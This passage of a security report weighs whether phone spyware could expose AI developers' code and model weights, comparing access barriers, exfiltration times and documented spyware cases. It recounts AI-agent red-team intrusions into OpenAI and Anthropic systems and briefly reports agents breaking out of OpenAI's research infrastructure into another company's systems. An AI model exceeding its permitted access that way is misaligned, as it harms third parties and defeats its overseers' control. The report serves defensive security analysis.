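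Hacktron used that account to propose a harmless change to the code, which proved that it had access. The researchers didn't read the source code or test how much further they could go. They wrote that the accounts could in theory have given them access to Slack and email, because people connect those services to ChatGPT and Codex. The whole process took less than 72 hours. Plumb dates it to July and Deutscher to June.

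Hacktron didn't touch anyone's phone, but the account that led to the code was an employee's ordinary ChatGPT account, and many people stay signed in to the ChatGPT app on their phones. If that employee did, an implant on the phone might have given the same access. OpenAI confirmed about 14 hours after Hacktron's report that it had fixed the sign-in flaw, but that fix alone wouldn't stop someone who got into an employee's account by infecting a phone.

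The repository was worth reaching, since sources told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report Deutscher relays, that it contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI says it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. The two accounts are compatible, because a repository can contain a lot of valuable know-how without containing the company's most valuable work.

Plumb points out that the review rules companies use to protect code shared by many teams don't limit who can read it. GitHub can require a colleague to review a change before it takes effect, so a single hijacked account can't easily add a backdoor. But GitHub sets read permissions for a whole repository, so if a company keeps all its projects in one repository, an agent that needs a single folder can read all the others too.

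A thief who wants insights only needs to read the code. Two-person approval protects the code from tampering but doesn't keep it secret. To keep a training method from most of its staff and their agents, a company has to put it in a separate repository. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should start by finding out which credential each agent uses and what that credential gives access to.

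### From code to the cluster and the weights

A developer trains its models on a computing cluster, a large group of linked computers with specialized chips. The developer's code can show an attacker how the company starts training jobs and where it stores the results, and it may contain a password left there by mistake. An attacker who learns where the weights are stored still needs access rights to copy them.

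The next barrier is that employees' access depends on their roles. An engineer who can read the training code may not be allowed to start a job on the cluster, and one who can start small experiments may not be allowed to open the latest model. An attacker with an implant on an employee's phone faces the same limits, so they might prefer the phone of someone who maintains the cluster to that of a famous researcher.

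Restricting how staff access the weights can add another barrier. RAND notes that people use weights all the time but seldom need to read them in full, so a company can let staff run, test and adjust a model through an interface that doesn't give out copies. An attacker who takes over a researcher's account could then ask the model questions, as the researcher can, but couldn't download it. Limiting the number of people who can bypass the interface also limits the number of phones that might lead to the weights.

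OpenAI's president, Brockman, similarly writes in *The Defender's Window*, an essay from the summer of 2026, that the company designs its systems so that several independent controls have to fail at the same time before something catastrophic can happen.

Barriers protect a company much better when they are independent. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three barriers. If the barriers are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But if an employee uses the same phone to sign in, approve the request and confirm the download, an attacker who controls that phone may get past all three at once. The chance is then close to one in ten, about the same as with a single barrier.

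The inner barriers can fail too, as a recent incident at OpenAI shows. Brockman recounts in his essay that a group of AI agents broke through OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked credentials. He admits that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. He doesn't mention any loss of weights, but the incident makes it harder to assume that an attacker who gets inside a research network will stay where they started.

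### How long it takes to send the weights

Size is one of the weights' best protections. RAND notes that frontier model weights run to terabytes, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. The illustrative figures below assume a steady upload of 20 megabits per second, which a phone on a good connection might manage.

| What the attacker sends | Assumed size | Time at 20 megabits per second |
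|---|---|---|
| A training pipeline of 30,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line | 1.2 megabytes | Half a second |
| Eight hours of speech at 10 kilobits per second | 36 megabytes | 14 seconds |
| A large code repository | 5 gigabytes | 33 minutes |
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 4.6 days |

The weights are nearly 28,000 times the size of the day's speech. An attacker could send the recording in less than a minute, but the weights would take 4.6 days to send continuously and wouldn't fit on most phones.

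A competent attacker would send the weights straight from the company's servers and use the phone at most to pass on instructions, which take up almost no space. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection of the kind found in data centers can transfer 1 terabyte in about 13 minutes. The size of the weights therefore protects a company only if the company limits how much data can leave the systems that store them.

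If a limit on outbound data allowed 10 gigabytes a day, copying 1 terabyte of model weights would take 100 days, and someone should notice in that time. An attacker could reduce this to 25 days by storing each number less precisely, which would shrink the weights to a quarter of their size but make the model somewhat worse. The limit would hardly slow the theft of the code repository, which could be copied in half a day, or of the training pipeline, which is only about 1 megabyte.

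### What developers say about their own security level

AI developers have said publicly what kinds of attacker they expect to stop, though mostly in their own terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened protection for the weights, including by requiring two people to approve access to them and limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other attackers without a state's resources, and didn't claim that they would stop the most capable governments. The protection Anthropic described roughly matches RAND's third level.

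Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale, recommending security in line with levels 2 to 4 depending on what a model can do. These are targets for models that reach certain abilities, so they don't show how secure Google's systems are now. Brockman's essay describes OpenAI's defenses without placing them on the scale.

None of these statements comes with an outside test against the attackers in question. Governments are the main customers for zero-click implants, and the most capable governments can build their own, so a developer that designs its protection against criminals may not have planned to stop an attacker with a good phone implant.

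Buying an implant doesn't give a government the other skills it would need to break into a guarded computing cluster. A small state could hire a spyware vendor to infect a researcher's phone and still have nobody who could get from the phone into the cluster.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral did this under an Anthropic program that lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find.

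According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral hadn't reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated what the findings meant for national security and didn't disclose all of its testing. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the business software. If that is right, Anthropic's own systems held up better than its suppliers'. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity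 before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Both companies have something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has customers to reassure.

Meeting transcripts and chat messages are much the same material a spy would hope to get from an infected phone. Cathedral got them without a microphone, because companies increasingly use software to transcribe their meetings. A developer that keeps phones out of a meeting room but lets an outside service transcribe the meeting is relying on that service to protect what was said.

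### Why an attacker might leave the phone alone

An older intrusion at OpenAI fits the same pattern. According to Digital Trends, someone got into an internal forum where employees discussed upcoming technology, and OpenAI told its staff about the incident in April 2023. The intruder didn't reach the systems that held the code and user data.

| Intruder | Way in | What they reached | What they didn't reach or test |
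|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown person at OpenAI, disclosed to staff in 2023 | Staff discussion forum | Employees' discussions of new technology | Systems holding code and user data |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Public help forum, then a sign-in flaw | Employees' accounts and an internal code repository | It didn't read the code or look for a way further in |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Business software from suppliers | Pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages | Code, weights and customer conversations, according to Anthropic |

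No account of these intrusions reports that anyone reached model weights. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the weights would withstand an attack, because Hacktron chose to stop and Anthropic shut Cathedral out.

All three ways in would appeal to an attacker on a limited budget. Hacktron needed three people, a few days and a subscription to an AI model from one of OpenAI's rivals, rather than an exploit chain worth millions of dollars. OpenAI paid the team $6,500 for its part of the discovery (Danny Bradbury, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, 2026). A foreign government would surely have offered more, but the work itself was cheap. If a company finds and fixes a flaw in its help forum, the attacker also loses much less than a spyware vendor that loses an exploit chain.

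These routes can also give an attacker more access than a phone does. Hacktron got into several employees' accounts at once and reached a code repository within three days. An attacker with an infected phone may wait weeks for its owner to attend the right meeting, and can reach the code only if the owner's phone or account connects to it.

AI has made phones a less attractive target relative to suppliers' software. Hacktron's first attempt failed because an older Claude model couldn't make the attack reliable, and a later one succeeded soon after Anthropic released a better model. The same models can help find flaws in phones, so phone exploit chains may become cheaper too. But a large company uses hundreds of programs from suppliers and only a few kinds of phone. Apple and Google can concentrate on protecting those few, while the maker of a personnel system may have a small security team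 and many customers.

A phone implant still has some advantages. Anthropic's monitoring picked up part of what Cathedral did within its systems, but a company can't see an implant on a private phone, which also hears conversations that no transcription service records. RAND points out that a state with an existing stock of tools pays much less for one more attack than the full price of developing it. Such a state may not have to choose between the phone and the supplier, because it can infect a researcher's phone to find out which supplier's software the team uses and then go in through that supplier.

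## What is known to have been lost when staff phones were infected

An attacker could plausibly get from a phone to an organization's code and servers, but so far the case for this is mostly reasoning about what an attacker could do. Several institutions have discovered that spies infected their staff's phones. In most of these cases, investigators know roughly when the infection happened and which spyware was involved, but very little about what the attackers took.

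### Kaspersky

Kaspersky is the most useful case because it is a security company. It was monitoring its own network, employs people who analyze spyware, and had strong reasons to find out what had happened to its staff's phones.

Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* reports that the company's researchers noticed the attack in traffic on its own Wi-Fi. Paganini (2023), in *Operation Triangulation*, says this network was reserved for mobile devices. That probably helped, because a phone's odd connections stand out more when no laptops or servers share the network. A company can also prevent office phones on such a network from connecting directly to its internal servers.

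Paganini dates the start of the campaign to 2019 at the latest, and Kaspersky announced it on 1 June 2023. The attackers therefore had at least three years and five months before anyone exposed them, even though few organizations are better equipped than Kaspersky to notice an infected phone. They wouldn't have been on every phone for all of that time, because each restart removed the implant.

The traffic showed only that some phones were contacting suspicious servers. To find out why, the researchers arranged records from the phones' backups on a timeline. This revealed traces of the compromise and the rough order of events, starting with an iMessage, according to their account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Operation Triangulation*.

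A backup doesn't include the phone's memory, where the implant ran, so recovering the attackers' code took much longer. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software, lists four Kaspersky reports on the attack, published between 1 June and 27 December 2023. The last was about the hardware protection the attackers had defeated.

Kaspersky's original announcement described a targeted attack on its management, according to the security company Sophos. Kaspersky also said it was confident it was "not the main target". Igor Kuznetsov, one of its research heads, was more cautious in the company's press release, saying only that there could be targets outside Kaspersky.

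The evidence for the infections is strong, because Kaspersky published the technical details and Apple fixed the flaws it reported. The claim that Kaspersky wasn't the main target has less support. It depends on what the attackers wanted, which can't be determined from the code on a phone, and a security company has a reason to prefer that conclusion. It may well be true, since the campaign had been running for years.

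Nobody outside Kaspersky and the attackers knows what was taken from the managers' phones. It might be a great deal, because the recovered modules could record meetings, search chats and copy passwords. The technical findings describe what the programs could do, without listing any stolen files or recordings. They cover the attack from the message to the implant and its command server, but don't trace it any further into Kaspersky's internal systems or products.

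Outsiders could have noticed some kinds of harm more easily than others. If the attackers had slipped malicious code into an update to Kaspersky's software, which runs on its customers' computers, customers and rival security companies would have had a chance of finding it. If they had only copied some source code, any evidence would be in Kaspersky's own logs. If they had overheard a manager discussing an unpublished report on some government's hacking tools, there would probably be no evidence anywhere. A spy agency that learned of such a report could withdraw its tools before Kaspersky exposed them.

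The best-documented loss in this case is the attackers' own chain of four previously unknown flaws. They had screened phones carefully to keep their exploits away from security researchers, but they lost the chain after using it on a company that employs many security researchers.

### A member of the European Parliament's spyware inquiry

Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist, was a member of the European Parliament and sat on its PEGA committee, which investigated Pegasus and similar spyware. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* reports that someone infected his iPhone with Pegasus during the committee's work.

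On the morning of 21 October 2022, his phone looked up an email address that a Pegasus operator was using. Two minutes later a Pegasus process used mobile data. Citizen Lab attributes the infection to a zero-click exploit that used HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, and then Messages. Pegasus was active on the phone again for nearly 22 hours on 6 and 7 March 2023, probably after the same kind of attack.

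Citizen Lab concludes that Pegasus "would have likely captured" private information about the committee's work from Kouloglou's phone, and possibly medical details too. In October 2022 the committee's members were discussing the draft of their first report, mostly by text message and email, and planning a visit to Cyprus and Greece. On the day of the first infection, Kouloglou was in the hospital for surgery. Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist who had been a target of Predator spyware and had testified to the committee, visited him there.

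That is a reasonable inference, since the discussions were on the phone and Pegasus can read messages. But Citizen Lab doesn't identify any particular message or recording that left the phone. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee spent about 15 months holding hearings, traveling and redrafting, and almost any date in that period would have been close to something important.

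Apple sent Kouloglou a threat notification on 2 March 2023, more than four months after the first infection and four days before the second. It sent two more over the following 13 months. He told Citizen Lab that he didn't recall any of them, and The Record reports that he says he never saw them. His phone was running iOS 15.5 at the time of both infections. By March 2023 Apple had released newer versions that, in Citizen Lab's assessment, fixed the flaws. If he had seen the first warning and updated at once, the second attack would probably have failed, assuming his phone could run the newer software.

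He had the phone examined only in May 2026, over three and a half years after the first infection. The Parliament's IT department offers to screen members' phones for spyware, but Citizen Lab suspects that too few members accept. It also suggests that the Parliament could give the big technology platforms a list of members' and staff accounts, with the account holders' consent, and ask to be told when a platform sends one of them a warning. Any large employer might want to make a similar arrangement.

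Citizen Lab's findings concern Kouloglou's phone and don't show an intrusion into the Parliament's own systems. An attacker may not have needed one to follow the PEGA committee, because so much of the discussion took place by phone. In 2024, *Politico* reported traces of spyware on two devices connected with the Parliament's security and defense subcommittee, but without wider screening nobody can say how many other phones were infected or whether any belonged to other PEGA members.

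### US diplomats in Uganda

In December 2021, Bing and Menn reported in *U.S. State Department phones hacked with Israeli company spyware* that an unknown attacker had used NSO's spyware on the iPhones of at least nine State Department employees, all either based in Uganda or working on matters related to it. Bajak (2021) put the number at 11, some of them foreign service officers and others apparently local Ugandan staff. The two figures are compatible, but both come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

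Neither report describes the attack. Engadget's *NSO spyware was reportedly used to target iPhones of US State Department* adds that it took place before Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, the part of iOS that draws images. Pegasus operators had used that flaw in zero-click attacks through iMessage, so this attack was probably zero-click too. NSO says its spyware doesn't work on phones with US numbers, but that limit doesn't protect Americans who use local numbers abroad, as these diplomats did.

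The loss is unknown. Associated Press' *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees* (2021) reported that it wasn't even clear what information the attacker was looking for. The official statement quoted in DW's *Israeli spyware used to spy on US officials* (2021) called commercial spyware a serious counterintelligence risk, but that assessment doesn't confirm that any secrets got out.

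Diplomats normally keep their phones out of rooms where they discuss classified material, so the attacker may have collected little of it. Their phones could still have revealed whom they met, which local officials confided in them and what they privately thought of the government. A Ugandan employee's phone might have been as revealing as an American's, since local staff often arrange the meetings.

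### Al Jazeera, twice

Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn* (2020) documents the largest of these cases by number of phones. In July and August 2020, Pegasus operators hacked 36 personal phones belonging to journalists, producers, anchors and executives at the news network Al Jazeera, apparently through a zero-click flaw in iMessage. Four operators took part, so more than one customer was interested in the network. Citizen Lab attributes one of the operators to Saudi Arabia.

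This case also comes closest to showing data leaving a phone. The investigation began in January, when Al Jazeera approached the researchers after suspicious messages arrived on a device its staff used to contact people for comment, according to an AFP report carried by The Edition, a news site in the Maldives. The researchers monitored the device's internet traffic and saw it secretly sending data to a hostile server. AFP reported that the data "could have included sensitive material", but the researchers could not tell what it was.

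Four years later, attackers reached the network's devices through online advertising. When a person opens a page with a targeted ad, advertisers often bid for the space in an automatic auction, and the bidders receive details of the person's device and sometimes its location. The winner's ad can include code that runs as soon as the ad appears. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes how the Israeli company Discover-Tech used this system to profile millions of people and deliver spyware to selected targets. Citizen Lab has high confidence that Al Jazeera devices were among those infected, with spyware from the Israeli vendor Candiru. Victims didn't have to click on anything, but they did have to be viewing a page or app that showed the ad.

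The evidence doesn't show that the 45 devices infected in the Al Jazeera attack were phones. The spyware file recovered from an Al Jazeera device was for Windows, according to *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026). Citizen Lab's summary refers only to "devices". Eldin (2026), in *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera's Computers*, calls all 45 computers, but his article is an opinion piece and doesn't explain how he knows.

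The figure of 45 infections is also uncertain. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, describes the devices of at least 45 journalists as infected, but EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) says that 45 were targeted, not confirmed infected. According to Rijo, the network logs showed devices contacting Discover-Tech's domains, then a Candiru server that checked them, then a Candiru command server.

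Al Jazeera's technology team noticed unusual patterns on journalists' devices in 2024 that continued into 2025, according to the network's account, republished in Grenada Chronicle's *Israeli ad-tech firm helped spy on Al Jazeera devices* (2026). In that account, the network does not name any story, source or document that the attackers obtained.

It also suggests that a device becomes infected whenever one of the malicious ads appears on it, which overstates the danger. Discover-Tech's ads ran on networks at the Pentagon and the International Criminal Court, among others. But the company's ads appeared on millions of devices, most of which were probably only profiled. Smalley points out that Citizen Lab didn't say how many officials' devices the attackers had compromised.

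| Victim | Period | Spyware | Devices | Zero-click? | Evidence of what the attackers took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | From 2019 at the latest; disclosed in 2023 | TriangleDB | Managers' iPhones | Yes | Recovered modules show what they could take |
| Al Jazeera | July and August 2020 | Pegasus | 36 personal phones | Apparently | Researchers saw unidentified data leave one device |
| US State Department | 2021 | Pegasus | 9 to 11 iPhones | Probably | None made public |
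| Member of the European Parliament | October 2022 and March 2023 | Pegasus | One iPhone | Yes, and probably the second time too | An inference from what he was discussing at the time |
| Al Jazeera | 2024 and 2025 | Candiru's | At least 45 targeted, including a Windows computer | Yes, through ads | No specific loss named |

None of these accounts shows an attacker going from an infected phone into the institution's internal systems.

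### Why the losses stay unknown

Part of the reason is technical. Investigators who examine a phone can learn that a Pegasus process ran on a certain morning and used the network, and sometimes how much data it sent. They can infer little about the contents from the amount, since 36 megabytes could be eight hours of compressed speech or nine photos. The best evidence of what an attacker collected is on the attacker's server, which investigators rarely see.

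Victims also have good reasons to keep quiet. The State Department declined to comment on the Uganda hacks, and the public learned of them from people who weren't supposed to talk. The victims who came forward had something to gain. Kaspersky could demonstrate its skill at catching spies, Al Jazeera could defend its journalists, and Kouloglou had spent years campaigning against spyware. A company that has lost a negotiating position or a training method gains little from announcing it, and the attacker might learn from the announcement which of its operations had failed.

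Another reason stolen knowledge is hard to trace is that the owner still has it. If a rival lab improves its training a few months after overhearing a conversation, the improvement looks like ordinary progress. The rival's own engineers may not know where the idea came from. Even the European Parliament, whose committee published its conclusions, would struggle to show that a government changed its answers because it had read the draft.

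An attacker who uses an infected phone to get into a company's systems should be easier to detect, because signing in leaves entries in the company's logs. But those entries may show only that someone used a valid password from an unfamiliar computer. If nobody examines the employee's phone, the company will probably blame phishing or a reused password. Okta faced this problem in 2023, when it could narrow the source of a stolen password only to an employee's personal Google account or a personal device. Some break-ins that began with a phone implant may therefore already be public but attributed to another cause.

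Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a loss to an infected phone that played no part in it. Suppose a company finds an implant on an engineer's phone and discovers a month later that someone has copied part of its code. The same attacker may have copied the code in a separate operation, or a different attacker may have done it. To connect the copying to the phone, the company would need specific evidence, such as the use of a password that existed only on that phone or a request sent from the phone itself while the engineer was asleep.

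### What the lack of evidence can support

How much anyone should read into the silence depends on how often a break-in would become public. Suppose that after infecting staff phones, attackers reach the institution's internal systems in a fraction q of cases, and that the public hears about it in a fraction r of those. The chance of hearing about no such break-in in n cases is then

(1 − qr)^n

No break-in to internal systems was reported in the four cases above where phones were clearly infected. If attackers got into internal systems half the time and victims always disclosed it, the chance of four cases without a reported break-in would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If victims disclosed a fifth of those break-ins, the chance would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It would be the same if attackers got in a tenth of the time and victims always disclosed it. We therefore can't tell from these four cases whether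 break-ins are rare or are common but usually undisclosed.

The lack of public reports is better evidence about harm that is hard to hide. If infected phones regularly led to shut-down networks, published archives or poisoned software updates, more people would have noticed, even if the victims wanted to keep it secret. The lack of reports is almost no evidence about overheard conversations, because those would almost never become public.

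The victims aren't a representative sample, either. Journalists, diplomats and politicians are worth spying on mainly for what they say and whom they talk to, so an attacker who has their phones may have no reason to try to reach internal systems. We therefore can't conclude that the attackers tried and failed. Of these victims, Kaspersky is the most like an AI developer, because it also has valuable code and research, but it is only one example.

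Investigators also tend to look where they already suspect an infection. Citizen Lab examined Kouloglou's phone because he asked, and the result changed what was known about a committee whose work had ended three years earlier. The number of confirmed cases at an institution depends on how many phones investigators have checked as well as how many attackers have infected.

### Frontier AI developers

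The security incidents at frontier AI developers that are publicly documented in the most detail involved a planted recorder, a help forum and suppliers' software rather than infected phones. The closest case to an infected phone is the dispute over the NICKNAME crashes, but in the published accounts, no AI developer confirms that an employee's phone was infected.

The real number of infections is unknown, since a developer that doesn't check its staff's phones is unlikely to find any. Kouloglou overlooked three warnings from Apple, the first while he was working on an inquiry into spyware, so a busy engineer could plausibly overlook one too.

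If a developer announced an infection, its statement would probably give the same details as Kaspersky's, namely whose phones were infected, roughly since when, and how the attack worked. It probably wouldn't list what the attacker had heard. But the developer could compare the secrets on the phone with its sign-in records to check whether the attacker had used them, which none of the accounts above settles. Even a finding that none had been used would help other companies, which have to decide how much to spend on protecting phones with almost no examples to guide them.
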